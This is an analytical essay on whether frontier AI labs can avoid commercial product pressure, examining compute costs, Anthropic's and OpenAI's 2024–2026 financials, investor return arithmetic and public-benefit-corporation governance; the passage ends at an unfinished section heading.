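# Can a frontier AI lab avoid commercial product pressure? Computing costs, investor returns and the record of the labs

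## The argument that frontier research forces a lab to sell products

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains, or is trying to train, AI models as capable as the best in existence. Most well-known frontier labs are companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. They research how to make models more capable and how to keep them safe. They also sell products, chiefly chat assistants and coding tools, and OpenAI has expanded into advertising and AI-generated video.

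A common argument holds that frontier research takes so much computing that only investors can pay for it, and that investors want a profit, so a lab that wants to stay at the frontier ends up building products, whatever its founders intended. If that is right, the economics rule out a frontier lab that takes its time or works on problems no customer has raised. People still try to build one. OpenAI began as an attempt to build AI free of outside commercial pressure, and by June 2024 the finance columnist Matt Levine was joking, in a line quoted by Willison (2024), that OpenAI kept producing new firms whose founders wanted to escape the commercial pressure there.

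*Stop calling them labs* argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should be called "AI companies", because laboratories do not sell software to hundreds of millions of people. Economists sometimes keep the word "lab" but include selling in its meaning. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) defines AI labs as companies that train frontier models and sell services derived from them. That definition settles the question of whether a frontier lab must sell products, since a lab that sold nothing would not count as one. A wider usage leaves the question open by including nonprofits, public institutions and research-only labs, meaning labs that sell nothing while they do their research, even if they plan to sell something later.

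### What the computing is for

In AI, "compute" means computing capacity and, by extension, its cost. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes chips, software and data centres in the term. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use hardware that their parent companies own.

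Building a model starts with pre-training, in which developers feed it huge amounts of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses by showing it good examples or rewarding good answers. To make a product, developers combine the model with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that gives the model GPT-5 a chat window and web access. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes more computing for every question a user asks.

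Research compute is what a lab spends on experiments and on training models, whether or not it sells anything. Most of it does not go into the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that those runs made up roughly a tenth of the total for OpenAI in 2024, and finds a minority share at two smaller Chinese companies too. The rest went on trial runs, generating artificial training data and unreleased models. Serving compute is what a lab spends on running finished models for users, so only a lab with users needs it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, after using more of it for research in 2024.

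The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts the division in one line. A lab splits its compute into a share *i* for customers, a share *x* for research on capabilities and a share *s* for research on safety, and

*i* + *x* + *s* = 1.

In the paper's main scenario, *x* is one half and *s* is 5 percent, which leaves 45 percent for customers. For a research-only lab, *i* is zero.

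### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Frontier research needs compute on the scale that the leading labs use.
2. Gifts and grants cannot pay for that much compute.
3. Those who can pay for it expect a financial return.
4. A return needs revenue, soon enough to keep the money coming.
5. The quickest revenue lies in chatbots and media products.

Therefore a frontier lab cannot avoid building chatbots and media products.

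OpenAI has made this argument itself. OpenAI (2024) went through the first four steps almost in order when it explained why it wanted to change its corporate structure. Donations would not cover the compute it needed, so it brought in investors. To raise more, it had to show that its technology could earn money before the company reached its scientific goal, "so we built our first product". The fifth step appears in a reply by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to users who complained about the company's priorities as it prepared a video app. According to Ukrainska Pravda, he wrote that it was nice to make people smile with new products and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". A company that simply wanted to sell products would have reason to give the same account, so these statements show that people inside a lab make the argument, but not that it is sound.

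Each premise can fail on its own, and they are not equally secure.

A lab that matched the best models on a small fraction of the leaders' research compute would refute the premise about scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the research-only lab Safe Superintelligence, came close to denying that premise in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that research needs some compute, but that it is far from obvious that it needs the largest amount ever assembled. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips from 2017. Sutskever added that much of what his rivals raise is earmarked for inference, and that their products also take up engineers, sales staff and research time. If he is right, headline budgets are a poor measure of the resources labs devote to research.

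Patel replied that the transformer became famous because people kept confirming it at larger and larger scales, not because of those small experiments. Sutskever agreed, and granted that much more compute helps if the aim is to build the best system. So the premise could be true for training the best model in existence, which is what makes a lab a frontier lab, even if it is false for finding a good idea.

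A lab can also avoid the pressure to sell products by delaying its research. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab's total compute quadruples in a year, so research that would take half of its machines today takes only an eighth of them if it starts twelve months later. The lab still reaches every milestone, but a year late. Whether this refutes the premise depends on whether a lab that is a year behind still counts as "frontier".

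The argument's premise is that gifts cannot pay for frontier-scale compute. A single donor or government that paid for it and asked for no stake in return would disprove this. OpenAI's donors did not give enough, but one organisation's failure to raise the money does not prove that no lab could.

The third premise would be false if a funder with enough money wanted something other than a financial return. A state, for example, might want security or prestige. A strategic investor, such as a chip maker or cloud company, is a harder case because it does want a financial return, but can earn part of it by selling to the lab or distributing its models.

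The fourth premise depends on the words "soon enough", and it would be refuted if investors kept funding a frontier lab for many years without revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes lab budgets as depending largely on investors' expectations and less on current revenue. Investors therefore keep funding labs because they believe revenue will come, and a product is one way, though perhaps not the only way, to support that belief. How long they will accept the prospect of revenue in place of revenue itself depends on the state of the capital markets. One contributor to a discussion of *Finance and AI timelines* argued that if money gets tight, investors will demand profits and labs will have to turn from pure research to products. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* suggested that the market had so far let labs grow at a loss, but would do so for only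 about one more round of capital. That is a guess about investors' patience, and the premise holds only if some such guess is right.

The last premise would fail if a frontier lab earned its early money mainly from something else, such as tools for programmers or access sold to other businesses. OpenAI sells more than chatbots and video. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), listed subscriptions, advertising and fees from developers who build on its models, and expected licensing deals and payment by results to follow. If only this premise fails, it still follows that a frontier lab must sell something, but the lab has some choice about what.

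### The strong version: only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Dominik Hermle makes the more drastic claim that investors and compute providers have so much leverage over the leading labs that the labs must maximise profit, regardless of their charters. His essay, *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write.

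The argument starts with a lab that cares only about safety. Even this lab has to be at the frontier, because it needs to understand the most capable models and attract the people who can build them. Staying there takes sums that only profit-driven technology corporations and, to a lesser extent, very large investors can supply. Suppose Microsoft had spent billions on a model and had serious reason to think the lab might never bring it to market because of scruples that went beyond legal liability. The spending would be imprudent, and at worst a breach of Microsoft's duty to its shareholders, since it could instead fund a less scrupulous lab or build one in-house. The safety-minded lab knows this, so it behaves like any other profit-maximiser. If it refuses, its backers move the compute elsewhere, the staff follow, and another lab takes its place.

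Hermle argues that when profit and safety conflict, a lab's internal rules will not determine the outcome. He does not think they always conflict, since a reliable model is usually also a better product.

This goes further than the five premises in one respect, because a lab could be obliged to sell a product and still forgo a good deal of profit by refusing certain customers or holding a model back for half a year. It goes less far in another, because nothing in the reasoning about leverage is specific to chatbots, and a lab that maximises profit would sell whatever made the most money.

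One objection is that the law lets some labs put other goals before profit. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines such a corporation as a for-profit company and requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Directors have wide latitude to put that benefit ahead of profit, because they satisfy the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". But only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they generally need at least 2 percent of the shares, so the public cannot force a board to favour the public benefit.

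In July 2026 a Delaware court confirmed this freedom. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control of it may have to get the best price for stockholders, but the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have that duty. The case is less reassuring about financial pressure. The company, MPower Financing, was running short of cash and risked breaching the terms of its loans, so its directors accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that would raise the lenders' share of the common stock from about a quarter to nearly 85 percent (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The lenders had influence because the company needed their money, and that is much closer to the kind of leverage Hermle has in mind than a legal duty would be.

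Fried and Reiter (2026) strengthen the objection in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised billions from profit-seeking investors while letting people whom those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the company, and the directors must ignore investors altogether on safety and security matters. If investors shunned every lab that did not seem devoted solely to profit, neither company should have been able to raise this money. OpenAI still found investors after it capped their profits in 2019, though by 2024 it was saying publicly that raising capital on the scale it now needed would require conventional shares. Anthropic's arrangement is limited by what Fried and Reiter call a kill switch, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders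 abolish the trust that guards the company's mission.

Both sides can also cite the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and soon had to take him back. Hermle sees them as evidence of Microsoft's power. Fried and Reiter stress that 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, which would make the staff the decisive force, but the employees were threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had the computers.

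### Four kinds of pressure

"Commercial product pressure" covers several things that people tend to run together. An invented case of each will help to keep them apart.

- **Pressure to sell** is the need to have a paying product at all. *A lab has eight months of money left, and no investor will meet its founders until it has a customer.*
- **Pressure on product type** is the pull towards one kind of product over another. *A lab with a modest business in software for chemists launches a companion chatbot, because that is where the users are.*
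- **Pressure on release timing** is the pull to release a model sooner than the lab otherwise would. *The safety team asks for three more months, and the lab ships on Thursday because a rival shipped on Tuesday.*
- **Pressure on the research agenda** is the pull of people and compute towards work that improves products. *Managers take six researchers off a study of why models deceive and set them to making the voice assistant answer faster.*

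A lab can escape one kind of commercial pressure and still face another. A lab owned by a rich search company might not need to earn money itself, but its parent may want the new model in the search engine by spring. The lab then faces pressure over timing, though not pressure to sell. A lab that deals only with law firms has resisted the pressure to build consumer apps, but it still has to sell, and the lawyers may end up steering its research. Even a research-only lab can face pressure. If it depends on staged financing, where each round of funding depends on what funders think of its progress, it may favour experiments that will look impressive before the next round.

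Pressure on the research agenda is the hardest to judge, because products can both take compute from research and help fund more of it. If the stock of compute is fixed, *i* + *x* + *s* = 1, and a chip that serves customers is unavailable to researchers. But the stock is not fixed. Friar describes a flywheel in which compute improves research, better research improves products, and product revenue buys more compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a research-only lab has 100 units of compute and a rival with a popular product has 300, of which 150 serve customers and 150 go to research. If research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, one of the cases that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers, the rival's research is about 22 percent faster.

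This arithmetic leaves out what the lab researches. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), Friar lists as one of OpenAI's advantages that customers' needs "help guide research and capacity". Someone who wanted the lab to study questions that customers do not ask could see that influence as a problem. Sutskever made a related point when he told Patel that the larger labs' compute is fragmented because it has to cover so many lines of work.

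A lab may also release a product for reasons other than commercial pressure. Sutskever likes the idea of sitting out what he calls the rat race, but he also sees a reason to release something early, because he thinks the world needs to see powerful AI in order to understand it. OpenAI says it learned from its first product how much safety in real use differs from safety in the laboratory. A lab with such motives might sell a chatbot without being forced to, so a list of products is not enough to settle whether the argument holds. The following sections examine whether each lab had to sell, what it sold, when it released its models, and what it chose to research.

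## What computing costs a frontier lab

The first premise is that frontier research needs compute on the scale the leading labs use. Outsiders could only estimate that scale until the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic prepared to list its shares on the stock market and had to publish a prospectus, the document that describes a company's finances to potential investors. OpenAI publishes no accounts, but reporters have seen its audited figures for 2025 and the quarterly results it sends to investors. Anthropic and OpenAI are the two largest frontier labs that do not belong to a bigger company, so their financial figures are the best available evidence on the premise.

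### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, as Mint reported from the amended prospectus of 2 November. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over the same months of 2025, which implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to about $18.8 billion. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives total expenses of $34.5 billion, so compute made up a little over half. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, so it spent almost $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

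News reports of the filing also gave a net loss of $104 billion, but very little of that is the cost of running the company. Anthropic raised money partly through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. As the company becomes more valuable, so do the shares the noteholders can claim, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss, although it pays out no cash. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* puts this charge at $94 billion. The charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

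The operating result excludes such revaluations, so it is a better guide to what the business costs. Over the nine months, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company attributed the reversal to compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

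Anthropic has used little of its investors' money. According to the original prospectus, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The difference, $9.4 billion, is roughly what it had used since its founding.

Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) published OpenAI's figures from audited documents that the *Financial Times* then verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss of $38.5 billion was larger for much the same reason as Anthropic's. Infobae's *OpenAI cerró 2025 con ingresos de USD 13.000 millones* (2026), citing *Financial Times* figures, puts the loss at around $8 billion without restructuring and other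 non-cash costs, including pay in shares and computing credits from Microsoft.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Jin and Driebusch's *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic* in the *Wall Street Journal*. Its operating loss, including share-based pay, widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to *Journal* figures cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen*. For the third quarter, Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion, larger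 than in the second quarter.

Anthropic, which first passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring of 2026, had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. As Dina (2026) points out in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, the true gap is somewhat narrower, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The gap in profitability is too large for this accounting difference to explain. By each company's adjusted measure of profit, Anthropic kept 15 cents of every dollar of sales, while OpenAI lost $1.09.

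### The contracts for future compute

Both labs have committed to buying far more compute than they have paid for so far. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, $447.5 billion (including that first year) before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. If Anthropic's sales stayed at the third quarter's level, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the first year.

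Anthropic cannot easily get out of its computing contracts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the machines, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. The main exception is a deal worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions for it to earn back what it has promised to spend.

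OpenAI's plans are of similar size. It has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026 it was reported to have raised its compute budget for the years up to 2030 to $750 billion, according to a headline linked from 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026). A company can cut its budget, so this figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's signed contracts.

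Contracts like these create a pressure to sell that does not come from investors. A lab that owes Amazon a fixed minimum needs customers even if its shareholders don't demand profits. But the lab also chose to sign, partly because it already had customers. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that demand for its models consistently exceeded the compute it had. Some of the bill is therefore a result of selling products and cannot be the original reason for selling them. Finding out how much requires breaking the bill into its parts.

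### Where the compute goes

A simple equation describes how fast a lab uses up its money:

cash used = research compute + serving compute + staff and other costs − revenue.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 fill in the terms, in billions of dollars:

5.93 + 3.02 + 8.03 − 16.29 = 0.69.

The result is the operating loss, which only approximates cash flow. Some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash, and thezvi reports that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for those six months.

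The first two figures here rest partly on estimates by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic reported spending $2.38 billion on running its models for paying customers, and free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of all compute, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. A year earlier that share was about half, so by this measure customers took up a smaller share of compute even though Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in between. However, Anthropic was short of compute and could not serve everyone who wanted to buy, which held down its spending on customers. It also treats its machines as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides who gets them.

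The best evidence for OpenAI is what it paid Microsoft, its main supplier of compute in 2025. According to Zitron, the total was $17.2 billion, of which OpenAI booked $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. Zitron thinks the research part is mostly the cost of training models. The total is close to a third of the $50 billion budgeted for 2026, which suggests that most of it was compute. By these figures, research received a little over 60 percent of the money, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for the same year was closer to an even split. The two measure slightly different things, since Zitron's figures divide payments to one supplier by accounting category, while Epoch AI tried to estimate how the machines were used.

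OpenAI pays for the computing needed to serve all of ChatGPT's users, most of whom use it for free. About 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Even a research-only lab would have to pay to run finished models, because researchers now hand much of their programming to AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

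The minority of research compute that goes to final training runs was about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its compatriot MiniMax, by the estimates of Denain and Wu. The research totals for the Chinese companies come from their stock market filings. For the final runs, Denain and Wu start from the number of arithmetic operations a model's training took and convert it to money:

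cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per hour × share of peak achieved) × price of a chip-hour.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. The chips that Denain and Wu assume can each do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, the training would take about 4.5 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million at $2 an hour. Varying the inputs over the main ranges that Denain and Wu allow gives a cost between $5 million and $22 million. Even $22 million is very small compared with the sums in Anthropic's accounts, so the cost of one training run is a poor guide to what a frontier lab costs.

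The fractions are rough. They measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than big training runs do, so experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending went on one video-generation model, in a family of products that brought in about a third of the company's revenue. "Research compute" in a company's accounts can thus include a good deal of work done for a product.

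### The bill for a lab with no users

A lab that kept its researchers and their machines but had no users would spend nothing on serving compute, advertising, a sales force or the fees that cloud companies take for reselling its models. It would also have no revenue. The published accounts are detailed enough to work out the effect, if everything under "cost of revenue" and "sales and marketing" is counted as a cost of having users.

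| Billions of dollars, rounded | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 | 16.3 |
| Serving and selling | 3.8 | 13.2 | 5.5 |
| Research and administration | 8.7 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| Actual operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 | 0.7 |
| Operating loss with no users | 8.7 | 20.8 | 11.4 |

The OpenAI columns use Zitron's figures. The Anthropic column combines the reported operating loss with the calculation by Tom's Hardware that 66 percent of revenue was left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing.

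In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's products brought in almost exactly what it cost to serve and sell them, so investors paid for all of the research. If the company had shut down ChatGPT and its other products, its operating loss would have been practically the same, at least on paper. The products could help fund research only indirectly, by persuading investors to keep paying or by growing into something more profitable.

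In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic earned about three dollars for each dollar it spent on serving and selling, and the surplus covered nearly all of its research and administration. Without users it would have lost $11.4 billion in six months instead of $0.7 billion. As recently as the first half of 2025, serving costs, partner fees and marketing took 98 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so its products were then in the same position as OpenAI's.

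The bottom row overstates what a research-only lab would need. Some of the staff and experiments under "research" exist to improve products, as at MiniMax. A lab without customers would need fewer lawyers and accountants. It would also have no reason to buy expensive compute at short notice to meet demand beyond its capacity. Such purchases pushed Anthropic into a loss in the third quarter. Sutskever goes further and argues that, once all such spending is excluded, a lab without products has research compute comparable to that of its much richer rivals.

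Even if half of Anthropic's research compute in early 2026 was really product work, the other half still cost about $6 billion a year. The bill has grown since. If research took two-thirds of compute in the third quarter, as it did in the first half, it cost about $6.5 billion that quarter, an annual rate of $26 billion, excluding salaries. Having no users would remove about a third of Anthropic's compute bill. The remaining two-thirds is the cost the premise concerns, and it is well above the cost of an ordinary research institute.

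### Can a lab get by on less?

These figures show what the leading labs spend, but perhaps another lab could do equally good research for less.

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly as chips and methods improve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes computing costs as plummeting while total spending climbs, because people use so much more computing. Labs that follow others can also skip the experiments that failed. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a kind that works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to it on some tests within months. Epoch AI guesses that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1.

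Leading labs have held only a short lead. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly come from labs with less compute. Between January and May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of capability. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found that the time open models took to catch up halved with each generation.

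Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Such a lab might try to innovate more than its rivals. Scarcity encourages thrift and risk-taking, but testing new ideas takes compute, and richer labs can pay researchers more. The essay notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models built on the transformer all came from OpenAI and Google.

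A poorer lab might instead copy richer ones. Knowledge leaks through publications, gossip and people changing jobs, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But rich labs read poorer labs' papers too, and a lab that copies still needs months to train its own version. Copying does not seem to remove the need for experiments either, since final training runs do not make up most of the research compute at MiniMax or Z.ai.

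Training on a stronger model's answers, loosely known as distillation, helps most in this analysis. Epoch AI thinks it might let a lab get very close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is thin, and distilled models perform worse as they get smaller. When DeepSeek used R1 to train a version of another company's model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it scored 72.6 percent on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent.

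Distillation is an unreliable way for a lab to escape commercial pressure, because it works only while a rival sells access to a better model. The leading labs could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to chosen customers.

Matching last year's frontier and staying at this year's are different tasks with different costs. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two measures that people often confuse: how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A follower that is four months behind by the first measure will not necessarily catch up to that level in four months.

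An average score can also hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The institutes gave models 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software and asked them to turn each into a working attack. The best closed models achieved the most severe kind of break-in on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The comparison covers only hacking, and the testers had switched off some safeguards on the closed models, but the gap still seems large.

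The money can be put in a formula. Suppose the cost of being at the frontier grows by a factor *g* each year, while the cost of repeating any particular achievement falls by a factor *f* each year. A lab that stays *L* years behind the leader then pays this fraction of the leader's bill:

1 ÷ (*g* × *f*)ᴸ.

Woodward and Rogoyski put *g* at between two and three and a half. Suppose *g* is three and, purely for illustration, *f* is also three. A lab one year behind then pays a ninth of what the leader pays, because the leader was spending a third as much a year ago and repeating that work now costs a third of what it did then. A lab four months behind pays about half. A modest delay therefore cuts costs substantially, and anyone content with last year's capabilities needs a much smaller budget than the leaders.

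But staying a year behind the leader saves only a fixed fraction of a growing bill. The lab must still triple its spending every year, as the leader does, so if it now spends a ninth as much as the leader, in two years it will spend what the leader spends now. It also cannot stop and live off what it has built, because others soon match any fixed level of capability, as Epoch AI observed of the small lead that frontier models hold over open ones. A cheaper method that the leaders could not copy would change this calculation, and Epoch AI does not rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

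## What different funders expect in return

A frontier lab that cannot cover its research costs from sales needs outside funding. According to the argument's third and fourth premises, the funder will expect a financial return and, before long, revenue. Venture capital funds are a good first test of these premises because they have a reputation for wanting the most. They buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them years later for many times what they paid, either to another company or on the stock market.

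### The outcome an investor needs

Suppose a fund buys a fraction *s* of a lab that investors value at *V*₀. It wants a yearly return of *r* and expects to wait *T* years. In the meantime the lab sells new shares to others, which shrinks the fund's stake by a fraction *d*. With probability *p* the lab succeeds and is worth *V*. Otherwise the fund gets nothing back. On average, the fund reaches its target if

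*p* × *s* × (1 − *d*) × *V* = *s* × *V*₀ × (1 + *r*)ᵀ.

The size of the stake cancels out, so the value the lab must reach if it succeeds is

*V* = *V*₀ × (1 + *r*)ᵀ ÷ ((1 − *d*) × *p*).

Take a lab that has no revenue and that investors value at $32 billion. The fund wants 30 percent a year for seven years, expects to lose 30 percent of its stake to dilution and gives the lab a 20 percent chance of success. In billions of dollars, the lab must then reach

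32 × 1.3⁷ ÷ (0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 1,434,

or about $1.4 trillion. The result depends heavily on two guesses, the chance of success and the return:

| Yearly return wanted | 10% chance of success | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.2 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| 30% | $2.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 50% | $7.8 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

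A return of 30 percent is close to what venture funds say they want. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and Kaplan, 2019), a survey of funds conducted before the AI boom, found an average target of 31 percent a year, or 29 percent among funds that invest in more mature companies.

But a target of this kind may already allow for failure. Bhagat shows in *Why do venture capitalists use such high discount rates?* that a fund that accepts a 15 percent return on projects of ordinary risk will ask for 42 percent from a young company it thinks has a 60 percent chance of success, and 74 percent if it thinks the chance is 40 percent. If the 30 percent in the example is a target for successful companies only, dividing by *p* counts the risk twice, and the lab needs to reach only $287 billion. If 30 percent is the average the fund wants across successes and failures, the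 fund has to earn about 64 percent a year on the successes.

In the $1.4 trillion case, success pays the fund about 31 times its money. Such returns are rare. *45% of European VC investments fail or do not secure high returns* (Manigart) describes a European survey in which only 9 percent of investments returned more than ten times the sum invested. Still, two labs, both with large product businesses by then, have reached about the value in the example. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, and *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate of roughly $1.5 trillion for Anthropic when it listed its shares that month.

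The investor in this formula needs a very large outcome but not an early product. The lab could sell nothing for six years and still satisfy the fund if someone would pay $1.4 trillion for it in the seventh. If success took ten years, the lab would have to be worth $3.2 trillion. The fund therefore has a reason to want success sooner, whether it comes from a scientific breakthrough or a chatbot.

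### What a trillion-dollar valuation assumes

Whoever buys the fund's shares will want to know how much the lab will earn. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) estimates the revenue that would justify the valuations at which investors bought shares earlier in the year, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process, and labs bill many customers by the token.

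The calculation treats a company as worth the cash it will produce, with future cash discounted at a rate *r*. If *R* is revenue in a given year and *m* is the share of it left as cash after all costs and investment, the price *P* should equal

*P* = Σ *Rₜ* *mₜ* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ + *R*₁₀ *m*₁₀ (1 + *h*) ÷ ((*r* − *h*)(1 + *r*)¹⁰).

The sum covers the first ten years, and the last term covers all later years, with cash growing at rate *h*. In the main case, the discount rate *r* is 15 percent, *h* is 2 percent and the cash margin rises from minus 10 to 25 percent. OpenAI then needs annual revenue of $1.32 trillion in the tenth year, and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion. With a 10 percent discount rate and a final margin of 40 percent, these figures fall to $347 billion and $386 billion.

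Prices have risen since. To justify their November 2026 prices, the two companies would need combined revenue of roughly $4.3 trillion in the main case and $1.1 trillion in the easier one. These figures are interpolated from Peterson's results for different valuations. In the third quarter of 2026, the companies were taking in about $108 billion a year.

Early revenue has very little effect on these results because about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it will earn after the tenth year. Doubling today's sales lowers the revenue needed in year ten by only 2 to 3 percent. OpenAI has reportedly projected a cash shortfall of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, but putting losses of that size into the first five years raises its required revenue by less than a quarter. To an investor who already believes the forecast, a product launched now is valuable mainly as evidence that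 the forecast is right, and much less as a source of cash.

Peterson also asks whether selling access to models could bring in enough. Ordinary subscriptions could not, since even 200 million consumer subscribers and 100 million business users would pay only $52.8 billion a year at the prices Peterson assumes. Developers and companies that pay by usage would have to supply the rest, which for OpenAI is $295 billion in the easier case and $1.27 trillion in the main one. Peterson judges this possible but demanding, and looks for signs of other income.

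OpenAI has taken ownership stakes in service businesses, in addition to the advertising, licences and payment by results that Friar described. Anthropic has bought a biotechnology startup. To fund either lab, services would have to grow far beyond anything that exists now, since a business the size of the consulting company Accenture would supply about 3 percent of the cash the lab needs. The labs have mostly not disclosed their financial share of scientific discoveries. When the biotechnology company Ginkgo began selling a product from experiments that GPT-5 had proposed, neither Ginkgo nor OpenAI said whether OpenAI would get a royalty.

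Peterson cannot establish what investors expected, and they may simply have overpaid. But if they are counting on drugs, materials or automated services, their return does not depend on chatbots, and the fifth premise looks weaker. The lab would still have to stay in business until that income arrived.

### Why the money comes in stages

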